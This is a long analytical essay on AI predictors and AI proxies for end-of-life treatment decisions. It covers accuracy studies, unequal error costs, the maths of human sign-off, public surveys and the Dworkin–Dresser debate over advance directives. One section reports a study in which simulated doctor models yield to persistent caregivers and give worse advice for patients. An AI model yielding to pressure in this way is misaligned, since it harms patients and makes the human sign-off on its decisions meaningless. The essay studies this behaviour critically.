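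According to the podcast, however, demographic facts such as age and sex predicted best, ahead of medical history and personal values. The personalised model still scored highest, at about 70%, and this may be because many weak clues about a person's values together add several points, even if none matters as much as age. But the result would do little to reassure someone who objects to being treated as a statistic, since even the personalised model apparently relied most on facts that a patient shares with many others.

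*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race towards more complex models, driven by the assumption that more data will bring more accuracy. In the Swiss study, however, a large amount of extra information about each person improved accuracy by perhaps ten points, which counts against collecting more data for its own sake.

### Learning from a person's earlier choices

A program might predict a patient's choices better if it knew how the patient had answered similar questions. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people chose repeatedly between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient.

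The researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, which they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 saw each patient's answers to 28 of 48 questions and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 72.7%) when the 28 sample questions were fixed, and 69.9% when the researchers picked them at random.

With only five sample answers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance. With ten, it rose to 64% and then plateaued. GPT-4 did better on questions where the two options differed more clearly, which a relative would probably also find easiest.

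Cheng and colleagues consider this accuracy comparable to human surrogates'. But the surrogates' 68% average comes from real families answering questions about other decisions. The AI was tested on simulated patients, who have no relatives to answer the same questions for comparison.

If simulated patients all have similar preferences, a program can score well by learning the average, without telling one patient from another. To address this, Cheng's team simulated 605 people with varied preferences in a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), based on a real study of kidney transplants. Each person made six choices between two kidneys, which differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted one of the six choices after seeing one, three or five of the others.

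| Simulated choice | Earlier answers GPT-4 saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 5 | 53% |
| Cancer treatment | 10 | 64% |
| Cancer treatment | 28 | about 70% |
| Kidney offer | 1 | 75.5% |
| Kidney offer | 3 | 78.2% |
| Kidney offer | 5 | 80.0% |

Predictions based on one answer about kidneys scored higher than predictions based on 28 answers about cancer treatment. GPT-4 can't have learned much about a person from one answer, so most of its success with kidneys probably came from knowing what nearly everyone prefers, such as a kidney that works for longer. Four more answers raised its score by 4.5 points, which is better evidence that it was learning about individuals.

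Even a perfect program could not score 100% on data like these. To simulate a patient, the researchers gave her a set of weights for the three features, which determined how much each kidney was worth to her. They used a mixed-logit model, so her choices also depend partly on chance. If one kidney is worth d more to her than the other, she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). When d is 1, even a program that knew her weights exactly would be right about that choice only about 73% of the time. Researchers can calculate the maximum expected score for simulated patients because they wrote the formula. An 80% score would be excellent if the maximum were 82%, but much less impressive if it were 95%.

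The team also asked GPT-4 how confident it was. Its average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it had seen one answer and about 79 when it had seen three or five, close to its actual accuracy. This is encouraging, but a family can't judge from an average whether to trust the prediction for one patient. A program that reported 79 for every patient would also look well calibrated on average, but its scores wouldn't show which patients it was likely to get wrong.

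At first, GPT-4 sometimes predicted the answer to the wrong question, so the researchers revised its instructions until it stopped. This is normal in early development, but the revised instructions need testing on new patients because they may work better for the original patients than for others.

### Adding the person's reasons

A program could also learn why a person made each choice. Suppose that Ruth, at 66, had chosen an option in each of several difficult treatment scenarios and explained her choices in her own words. A program could use her choices and reasons to predict what she would choose in a situation she had never considered.

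For ACPAgent, Sim and colleagues collected both choices and the reasons behind them. But the program's 86.7% agreement rate doesn't measure how well it predicted choices, so the study can't show how much the reasons improved its predictions. A fair test would run the same program with and without the reasons.

Reasons might help because they can bear closely on the decision. Ruth's dread of being a burden can be interpreted in many ways, which may be why personal values were weaker predictors than age and sex in the Swiss study. Knowing that she would accept a month on a ventilator but not permanent ventilation, and why, would give a clearer idea of what she would choose. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of programs that predict how patients will rate their own health after treatment, also suggests that closely related information helps. The most useful input was often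 the same kind of questionnaire, filled in before treatment.

A small test would give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a program predicted five decisions for each of 12 patients and got 48 of the 60 right, it would score 80%. Getting two right instead of five for just one patient would lower the score to 75%. Answers from the same person also tend to be similar, so 60 decisions by 12 people provide less information than 60 decisions by 60 people.

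How to interpret an accuracy score also depends on how difficult the scenarios are. If patients are evenly split on them, always predicting the most common choice would score badly, and relatives would probably be less accurate than usual. A score of 80% would then be more impressive than the same score on questions that nearly everyone answers alike.

The most natural comparison for the program is a relative who has read the same record. If Ruth's daughter read all her mother's choices and explanations and then predicted Ruth's answers as well as the program did, the value would lie in the record, and the family would not need the program's prediction. Marchegiani makes the same point about emails, which are much weaker evidence than this record.

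Such a program would also work only for people who had made a record. Ruth never did, so it could not help her children. It would be more useful to people like the six Singapore participants without a trusted proxy, who could start a record now.

### Equal scores and unequal mistakes

Suppose 75 out of 100 people would refuse a treatment and 25 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal would be 75% accurate, which compares well with most scores in this field, but it would be wrong about everyone who wants the treatment.

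Two error rates show the problem. One is the share of people who want treatment but are predicted to refuse it, so doctors might wrongly withhold it. The other is the share who would refuse treatment but are predicted to accept it, so doctors might wrongly give it. Here are invented results for the rule and two programs on the same 100 people.

| | Right overall | Treatment wrongly withheld | Treatment wrongly given |
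|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict refusal | 75 of 100 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 75 (0%) |
| Program A | 75 of 100 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Program B | 70 of 100 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 25 of 75 (33%) |

Program A is as accurate as the rule, but it identifies 15 of the 25 people who want treatment. Program B is the least accurate of the three, but whether it is the worst depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, the rule causes 100 units of harm, A 55 and B 45. If wrongly giving treatment is twice as bad as wrongly withholding it, as Ruth's daughter might think, the order reverses, and the rule causes 25 units, A 40 and B 55.

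*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* addresses similar mistakes in forecasting recovery for patients with prolonged seizures. The guideline panel, which included a patient representative, agreed that most patients and surrogates would consider a death caused by a wrongly hopeless forecast far worse than a long period of uncertainty. The panel also recognised that people's values vary greatly. A predictor could account for that variation if patients said in advance which mistake they feared more.

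Human judgments can be lopsided too. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues surveyed 5,965 people about what surrogates should choose for hypothetical patients, according to HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026). For patients with dementia, participants recommended life-sustaining treatment only 41.0% of the time when the patient's directive asked for it, and 7.6% of the time when the directive asked for comfort care only.

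Participants were recommending decisions, not predicting them, but their answers show how a single accuracy score could mislead. If the directives are treated as the right answers, participants went against 59.0% of requests for treatment and 7.6% of requests for comfort care. If nine out of ten patients with dementia asked for comfort care, the same participants would match the directives about 87% of the time, but most of the patients who wanted treatment would still not get it. For patients without dementia, participants recommended treatment in 66.3% of cases where the directive asked for it, so the problem depends heavily on the patient's diagnosis.

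A developer who reports only average accuracy might also not notice that a model predicts poorly for one group of patients. Ahmad reports that Hispanic patients in the United States, like Black patients, are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from one group, of whom 80% would refuse CPR, and 100 from another, of whom 40% would refuse it. A model that always predicted refusal would be right for 76% of patients overall but only 40% of the smaller group.

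### What counts as the right answer

All these scores require a correct answer to compare with the prediction. In a post for BMJ, a team of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who wanted to build a resuscitation predictor say that choosing this answer quickly became a problem. They had to decide whether to train the program to predict a patient's recorded code status (the order on whether to attempt CPR) or the one the patient would have wanted.

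Doctors' recorded orders are an appealing source of training data because hospitals have thousands of them. But in a study cited by *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, these orders matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time, so a program that predicted the orders perfectly would have matched those preferences no more often.

Most researchers therefore ask people with capacity what they would want. Their answers are clear, but the question may differ from the one doctors face. The Swiss survey asked about cardiac arrest in general. In the Singapore study, most people chose CPR for a sudden, treatable illness but refused it in the last weeks of life. A single yes or no would not show that their choice depended on the situation, and a program that predicted that answer correctly could still be wrong about what a patient would want in their actual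 condition.

People may also answer from false beliefs. Only 9.3% of participants in the study by Meier and colleagues correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to hospital discharge after CPR outside hospital. Those who overestimated survival were more likely to want resuscitation. A program that predicted all their answers correctly would score 100%, even though some of them might choose differently after a short talk with a doctor. Whether it should predict the answers they gave or the ones they would give with better information is a moral question that accuracy scores can't settle.

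Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports that the Harborview researchers, who hope to predict correctly about two-thirds of the time, can check predictions only for patients who survive. If doctors relied on such a program, the most serious mistakes would be the hardest to find. If the program wrongly predicted that a patient would refuse life support, and doctors withheld it, the patient would probably die without being able to correct the prediction. Patients whom doctors had treated against their wishes would be more likely to appear in the results, because treatment would keep some of them alive.

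Even a survivor's account of what she would have wanted is imperfect evidence. A woman who would have refused a ventilator may be glad of it once she is home and sincerely believe that she would have wanted it all along. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* describes this hindsight bias and notes that only a minority of patients regret their treatment. None of the studies it reviewed adjusted for this bias. The review also notes that many researchers assume hypothetical cases are enough to measure a predictor's accuracy, although illness can radically change people's preferences.

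Earp and colleagues accept that no method can prove what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, whether the prediction comes from relatives, doctors or machines. They conclude that researchers should compare the available methods with each other. That is reasonable, since families have to decide somehow. But a comparison is useful only if the answers used to score it are close to what patients would want when a real decision has to be made. A program could predict questionnaire answers better than relatives do and still be no better at predicting those wishes.

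### What a better test would need

Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could, for example, recruit patients before major heart surgery, some of whom will probably spend time unconscious. They would ask the patients about decisions they might face, and have a program and a relative each predict the answers from information that existed beforehand. Patients who recovered could answer again. A large change in their answers would show how quickly a correct prediction can go out of date, although the second answers would not settle what the patients had wanted before.

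The test should cover breathing tubes, feeding tubes and time-limited trials as well as CPR. Researchers would ask Ruth about each one, describe her chances and check that she had understood them. Some decisions should be unlike anything in the program's training data, because real illnesses seldom match a prepared scenario.

The program would need to beat several simple alternatives on the same questions:

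- always predicting the most common choice in that scenario
- repeating the person's answer to the most similar earlier question
- a formula that uses only age, sex and medical condition
- a relative working alone
- a relative who has read everything the program has.

The first of these is impossible to calculate unless researchers publish how many people wanted each treatment. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule based on what most Americans find acceptable, and had to exclude scenarios from studies that did not report the patients' preferences.

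Researchers should also ask each person the same questions twice, perhaps two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. Earp and colleagues cite a language model that used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their answers after two weeks. Such figures need careful interpretation because accuracy can mean the share of all answers predicted correctly, or that share divided by the share of answers people repeat. If people repeat 80 of their 100 answers and a program matches 68, its accuracy is 68% by the first measure and 85% by the second.

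Both the program and the relatives should be able to answer "don't know." The results would then include how often each gave that answer, and how often each was right otherwise. Researchers should also check that confidence matches accuracy. Among patients given a 70% chance of refusing treatment by the program, about 70% should refuse, and this should hold for Black patients and for patients with unusual religious views as well as for the whole sample.

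Such a test would need many people. Suppose one person in four wants a treatment, and the program wrongly predicts refusal for 40% of those who want it. To measure that error rate to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 370 people who want the treatment, and so nearly 1,500 people in total. Measuring it separately for a minority group would take many more. Researchers should also finalize the program's instructions before the test begins, so that they cannot improve the score by changing them afterwards.

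Testing cannot establish how accurate a predictor has to be. Earp and colleagues say they have forthcoming results on what accuracy patients and relatives would require, and that the accuracy needed to justify the cost is a further ethical question. The accuracy required probably depends on who would otherwise decide. A program that is right 70% of the time might add little for a man whose wife has discussed every likely decision with him. It could be the best evidence available for a patient whom nobody in the hospital has met, provided it does better than assuming the patient wants what most people want.

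## What human sign-off adds and what it costs

If a human has to approve an AI's decision, the patient's treatment depends on how the signer responds as well as on how accurate the AI is. Critics worry both that signers will approve whatever the AI decides and that they will reject its decision when it is right.

### Approving whatever the AI decides

Starke and Jox state the first worry in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*: "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." The P4 is a predictor that only advises. The worry is stronger for a proxy with human sign-off, because the AI has already reached a decision and the relative has to stop it.

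Whether relatives may stop it is partly a legal matter. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that a very accurate P4 would create a moral or legal duty to follow it, since its prediction might count as the ultimate form of substituted judgment. The doctor could then no longer object that Ruth would come to enjoy her grandchildren's visits, because that is an argument from best interests, and substituted judgment takes priority.

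Legislators could rule out a legal duty of this kind. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, California passed a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. A daughter who signs as a surrogate is not a clinician, so she would need separate protection. Even a right to disagree with the AI won't help a relative who is too frightened to exercise that right.

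There is very little evidence on how relatives would respond to a program's recommendations. In the Singapore workshops, participants accepted nine of the 19 recommendations that contradicted their own choice and rejected the other ten. But they were deciding for themselves, and a daughter who is guessing what her mother would want has less basis for rejecting a recommendation that is stated confidently.

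### Overruling it when it is right

Surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes have little reason to defer to an AI. Medical Xpress's *Health surrogates for older adults often don't know their care preferences* (2018) describes a study led by Terri Fried at Yale, which compared the answers of 349 patients aged 55 and over with those of their surrogates. It found that 75% of the surrogates were extremely confident that they knew the patient's preferences, but only 21% of all surrogates actually knew them, so at least 54% were extremely confident and wrong. If surrogates like these had to sign off on an AI's decisions, their confidence would be a poor guide to when they should reject one.

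Signers may also overrule a wish they know about. In a survey experiment by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), respondents were more likely to overrule a hypothetical patient with dementia when the patient wanted life-extending treatment. CU Anschutz's *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (2024) reports that respondents made the opposite error for patients without dementia, favouring life-extending treatment even when the patient had asked for comfort care.

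The respondents were members of the public reading about strangers, so relatives may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, a signer's rejections will be concentrated among patients whose wishes seem unreasonable for someone in their condition. Those are the patients a predictor built on personal data is meant to help.

CU Anschutz concludes that older adults should choose a proxy whose preferences resemble their own. The same advice would work for choosing the person who signs off. Relatives tend to project their own wishes onto the patient, which does little harm if the wishes are the same.

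### When sign-off makes decisions more accurate

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. A signer wrongly overrules a share o of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is then:

p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

The first term represents the right answers the signer keeps, and the second represents the wrong answers she catches. Sign-off improves accuracy only if she catches more errors than she creates, which means (1 − p)c > po, or equivalently c/o > p/(1 − p).

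If the AI is right 60% of the time, the signer must be at least 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold rises to about 4.5 if the AI is right 81.7% of the time, and to 9 at 90%. A more accurate AI needs a more discerning signer because there are more right answers she could mistakenly reject and fewer wrong ones for her to catch.

Here are four invented signers, each checking 100 decisions by an AI that is right 80% of the time. The threshold is 4.

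| Signer | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers corrected | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Ignores the AI and is right 68% of the time | 32% | 68% | 68 |
| Checks with some skill | 10% | 30% | 78 |
| Checks with more skill | 5% | 40% | 84 |

The signer who approves everything adds nothing to accuracy, and the one who ignores the AI replaces its accuracy with her own. The third signer makes the decisions slightly worse, even though she is three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

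You can't tell what the signers did just from a fall in accuracy after sign-off. Suppose researchers test a program on five decisions for each of 12 patients. The program alone gets 49 of the 60 right (81.7%), but only 37 are right (61.7%) after relatives have the final say. If the relatives corrected none of the program's 11 errors, they overruled 12 of its 49 right answers, or about 24%. If they corrected half of the errors, they overruled about 36% of the right answers. The relatives were no use as checkers in the first case, while in the second they spotted many mistakes but distrusted the program too much. A better explanation of the program's reasons might help in the second case.

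A sample that small could also mislead badly. If four of the 12 relatives rejected every prediction, and the program had been right about four of the five decisions for each of their patients, they would have overturned 16 right answers and corrected four wrong ones. That net loss of 12 would account for the whole fall, even if the other eight relatives accepted every prediction.

The threshold also depends on which mistakes matter most. Suppose signers check only decisions to withhold treatment, and a family considers it four times as bad to withhold treatment wrongly as to give it wrongly. Each error a signer catches therefore counts as much as four she creates. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the threshold drops from 4 to 1, and the third signer becomes worth having. For Ruth's daughter, who fears years of unwanted treatment more than an early death, the threshold would be above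 4.

### Patients who want to leave room

The formula counts every rejection of a correct prediction as a mistake, but some patients would not. Sehgal and colleagues reported in 1992 that many dialysis patients wanted their surrogates to have considerable leeway. If Ruth had told her children to use their own judgment, her daughter could reject a correct prediction and still be doing what her mother asked.

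A later study of dialysis patients, *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), had similar results. In it, 50% of patients had discussed their end-of-life preferences with relatives and 6% with doctors. For future discussions, 91% wanted to include their family and 36% their doctors. Of the laws the researchers asked about, patients were most comfortable with one that gave their family the authority to make decisions for them once they lost capacity.

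These results are decades old, and the choice was between relatives and doctors, without an AI option. Dialysis patients may also be unusual because they depend on a treatment to stay alive, and their families often live with it too. Some patients may have given their families leeway because they assumed the families would guess their wishes correctly. Few patients still put family involvement first once they learn how often surrogates are mistaken.

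A planning tool that records whether Ruth would accept a feeding tube could easily also record whether her children may decide otherwise, and whether both must agree. Researchers could then count a rejection as an error only when the patient had wanted to allow no leeway, which would make the scores for sign-off fairer and probably higher.

Patients usually give leeway to a particular person, though. A woman who trusts her son to depart from her wishes has not given the same trust to whichever doctor is on duty. For a patient without relatives, the argument from leeway does not justify letting the signer overrule, so sign-off has to be justified in some other way, such as by improving accuracy.

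### A name on the decision

Human sign-off also adds accountability. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient and family councils at nine hospital sites in one US network. Participants wanted a clinician to interpret the AI's output and be the final arbiter of care. They had placed their trust in a person and accepted AI only if that person stayed in charge. Their average agreement that AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions was 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly all the participants were white and most had degrees, so this average is weak evidence about patients in general.

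Stein and colleagues conclude that a doctor who disagrees with an AI doesn't have to tell the patient, because doctors often weigh conflicting scans and test results without listing them. That is reasonable for a program that reads scans, but an AI proxy's answer is supposed to be the patient's own decision. Quietly setting it aside would be closer to ignoring an advance directive, and the doctor should tell Ruth's family.

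A signature can also put the blame on someone who had little control over the decision. If Ruth's son approves a one-line recommendation at two in the morning, the record will name him as the person responsible, even though he had no way to check the recommendation. In October 2026 the American Medical Association released a framework for AI systems that perform clinical functions. According to KFF, it raises the questions of what oversight is appropriate and who is accountable for the outcomes, but it sets no requirements for doctors or developers. For now, a hospital that asked relatives to sign would have to decide for itself what the signature meant.

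Signing may help a family accept the death, and participant 8 in Singapore expected it to bring closure. It may also leave a daughter feeling that she ended her mother's life. Research on surrogates' guilt shows that this is a real danger, and it isn't known whether approving an AI's decision is less painful than making one. Some relatives might prefer to be present for the decision and have a doctor sign.

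The best argument for sign-off is probably that facts change. Suppose an AI proxy decides on Monday, from Ruth's records, that doctors should not operate. On Wednesday she squeezes a nurse's hand when asked, which she could not do before. Her son sees this, but the program doesn't have that information, so he has a good reason to delay the decision even if the program predicts his mother's wishes as well as he does. In the formula's terms, signers who step in only when they have new information will correct many errors and create few.

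A sign-off form could ask why the signer is refusing. If the facts have changed or the AI has misread the record, the AI could run again with the correct information. If the signer simply disagrees, the outcome could depend on how much leeway the patient gave her. Relatives would then spend most of their effort checking things they can observe.

### Relatives who argue with the AI

Letting relatives add facts also lets them press the AI for the answer they want. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, an October 2026 paper, measures how often such pressure works. The researchers wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidance, split equally among older adults, children and animals. One language model played the caregiver and another played the doctor or vet, for up to five exchanges. The caregiver only asked for advice in some conversations, but in others kept asking for an option that was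 worse for the patient according to the guidance.

The researchers then took the cases in which a model first gave a neutral caregiver appropriate advice and counted how many received inappropriate advice by the fifth reply. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 3.9% with a neutral caregiver and 33.9% with one who wanted the worse option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the shares were 19.3% and 70.2%. Across six models, the increase ranged from 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points.

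When the caregiver asked for the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of first replies, and the total rose to 42.0% when the caregiver persisted with a single follow-up. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed most of these failures.

The models also gave in to a relative about as readily as to the patient. In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the same worse option. Pressure from the patient increased inappropriate advice by 35.4 points and pressure from the child by 33.4, a difference that could be due to chance. When the child applied the pressure, the models seldom asked about the patient's preferences or recommended checking them. They did so in 12.6% of the replies that first gave inappropriate advice and in 17.5% of the final replies in conversations with no inappropriate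 advice.

These percentages come from simulated conversations in which the caregivers never gave up and another language model judged the advice, so they don't estimate what happens in hospitals. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also found that pressure made the advice worse, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with the automatic judge's 46.7 on the same conversations. None of the models was acting as a proxy with a record of the patient's wishes. Such a record might help a model resist pressure. However, clinical guidance supported an answer in each test case, and decisions like Ruth's often have no such answer, which might make pressure harder to resist.

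If the result carries over even partly, the usual idea of sign-off has a gap. Ruth's daughter could argue with the AI until it recommended refusing the operation, then approve that recommendation. The record would show the AI and a relative in agreement, when the only opinion was the daughter's. A hospital that checked for overruling by counting rejected recommendations would find nothing wrong.

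Telling the model to resist pressure seems to help only a little. In the cases about children, the researchers added an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging what the caregiver wanted. When caregivers pressed for the worse option, the share of inappropriate advice fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be safer to save the AI's decision before any relative can talk to it, so that the log also includes the answer it gave without pressure.

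Separating information from pressure will sometimes be difficult. For every model, caregivers did the most harm when they wanted the worse option and stressed whether care was manageable. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure with these caregivers was 65.2%. But if Ruth's daughter says she can't look after her mother at home, that affects Ruth's chances of going home with help, and an AI should take it into account. The AI should not treat her statement as evidence that Ruth would have refused the operation. The log could record it under the care available and leave the account of Ruth's wishes unchanged.

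### What the public accepts

Most Americans want a human to make the final decision. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review (HealthDay, 2026). In a separate survey of clinicians, just 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would accept AI decisions that a doctor could override.

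Respondents hardly distinguished between an AI whose decisions a doctor can override and a doctor who decides with an AI's help. For medical images, 53% were comfortable with the first and 52% with the second; for medication, 49% and 45% were. Starke and Jox would say that this distinction disappears in practice. People may also hear "a doctor can override it" and assume that the doctor will have thought the decision through.

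Other surveys found less support. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 3% of 3,488 adults were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47% were open to it with a final human review, and 41% were not open to it at all. In their own care, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment. Part of the gap with Gallup's result may come from wording, since Gallup's question included the promise of an override. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that support for AI in health care had fallen from 52% of adults in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

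None of these questions concerned an AI proxy at the end of life. The respondents were picturing a doctor checking a diagnosis against medical evidence, so their answers may not apply to a daughter checking a decision against her memories of her mother. A person could reasonably want a doctor to review an AI's reading of a scan but not want her relatives to review an AI's interpretation of her wishes, especially if she trained the AI because she did not trust them.

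The demand for more control is easier to apply. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 63% of adults wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, three times the share who were comfortable with the say they had. Ruth could have had that say at 66, when she explained what she meant by "prolonged". The same conversation could have covered whether an AI would be allowed to decide for her, which of her children had to approve, and what would happen if the other one objected.

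## Whether the AI should hold to earlier wishes

Anything Ruth told an AI at 66 would be eight years old by the time her doctors used it. She might have changed her mind in those years, while she still had capacity. The stroke might also leave her with new likes and dislikes but without the capacity to decide on her treatment. Most of the philosophical debate is about people in that condition, and its standard example is a woman called Margo.

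### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what seemed a random order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993), as Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives*. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. He thought her doctors should follow the directive.

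In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why competent adults are allowed to make choices that are bad for them. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects it because autonomy also protects people who knowingly act against their interests, such as a smoker who would rather quit, or a patient who gives up treatment so that someone else can have it. He prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone who refuses treatment in advance is deciding what the last part of her life should be like, and Dworkin thinks her decision keeps its authority after she loses the capacity to make another, a principle he calls precedent autonomy.

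Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it. If he begs while competent, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, because the plea is a new decision. If an accident has deranged him, the document stands, because he no longer has the capacity to revoke it. Dworkin applies the same reasoning to a dementia patient who pleads for treatment she once refused. He admits that the result is harsh and that doctors may be unable to refuse her, but insists that treating her would violate her autonomy.

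The deranged Jehovah's Witness is an easier case than Margo, because he may recover and be appalled that doctors gave him blood. Dworkin denies that this future regret is why doctors should withhold it. He argues that they should give blood to a competent Witness who begs for it, even if the Witness is certain to regret it later. But that shows only that future regret doesn't outweigh a competent decision. Future regret might still matter when the patient can't make a competent decision, and Margo will never recover and regret her antibiotics.

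*Life's Dominion* adds an argument about what is good for Margo. Carter explains that Dworkin separates experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life better as a whole. Margo can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so Dworkin relies on the last one she formed. He concludes that following the directive is in her best interests too.

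### What Margo's happiness counts for

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Her slides for a talk, *Advance Care Planning*, list three reasons for limiting such directives: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and the directive may harm the person who now has dementia. Margo, for example, signed her directive before she had dementia, so she had to predict what living with it would be like.

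In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position, disputing Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a woman who once prized independence above everything and refused to have her life prolonged if she developed Alzheimer's. She no longer cares about independence but still values her family. She may be too confused to act on that value, but on Jaworska's view a surrogate can help her do so, and her present values therefore take priority over her old ones.

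Dworkin could reply that the values Margo has with dementia aren't really hers. Carter thinks doctors should overrule Margo's directive when the treatment is painless, but he offers Dworkin a comparison with a hallucinogenic drug, since nobody wants to be held to opinions they expressed under its influence. The comparison is fair for a night of confusion, but much less convincing for someone who has loved the same people and enjoyed the same garden for three years and will not recover.

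Dresser's position seems stronger for a contented patient and a simple treatment, and Dworkin's for a patient who no longer enjoys anything. The dispute doesn't arise for a permanently unconscious patient, who has no new interests to set against the old ones, but it could easily arise for Ruth. Suppose she survives surgery with severe damage to her thinking and, a year later, at 75, is visibly happy whenever her grandchildren visit her nursing home. If she then caught pneumonia, an AI that repeated her remark at 66 about preferring death to a nursing home might misrepresent her, even though it reported her earlier view accurately.

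Dworkin's argument also gives only limited support to using AI to predict a patient's wishes. He requires a decision that the patient actually made in the past about the circumstances she is now in. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit her habits better than consenting. An AI's prediction therefore doesn't carry the authority of precedent autonomy, however accurate it is, though he would allow it as evidence of her best interests.

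Ruth's single sentence about "prolonged life support" barely counts as a decision about antibiotics. In *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, Barzun (2023) supports enforcing directives in general, but argues that if a directive is vague, the patient's proxy may make a fresh judgment of her life as a whole, including what the person she is now adds to it.

### How often people change their minds

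Even Dworkin gives no authority to a wish the patient abandoned while she was competent. A record needs to contain her last competent decision, so it matters how quickly such decisions go out of date.

In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. People who were seriously ill, had more education or had planned their care tended to be more consistent. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it.

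Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, which covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise instead of relying on documents.

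The two reviews partly measured different things. Murali's team counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers rose by about seven percentage points with each extra interview.

Some of that rise may be noise. Suppose a patient's real wish never changes, but in each interview she has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer because she is tired or misunderstands the question. About 18% of such patients would appear to change their wishes over two interviews, and 52% over seven. The studies in the review used two to seven interviews.

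Patients' wishes do not change in one general direction that an AI could use to correct an old record. In single studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who felt hopeless moved towards preferring quality of life over length, those who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards aggressive treatment, and those who had recently been in hospital moved towards wanting to die at home. Age and gender made no difference. One study found that patients who initially wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals, which fits poorly with Auriemma's finding that refusals are more stable.

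For Ruth, the uncertainty is very large. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that 86% of 85 older people in Granada gave the same preferences after 18 months. If people kept changing at that rate, only about 45% would hold the same preferences after eight years. But *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that only 700 of 5,646 older Americans, or 12%, changed over eight years. The Granada questionnaire covered six illnesses, while the American survey asked whether people's living wills limited treatment. The American survey would therefore have missed anyone who changed their mind without changing their living will.

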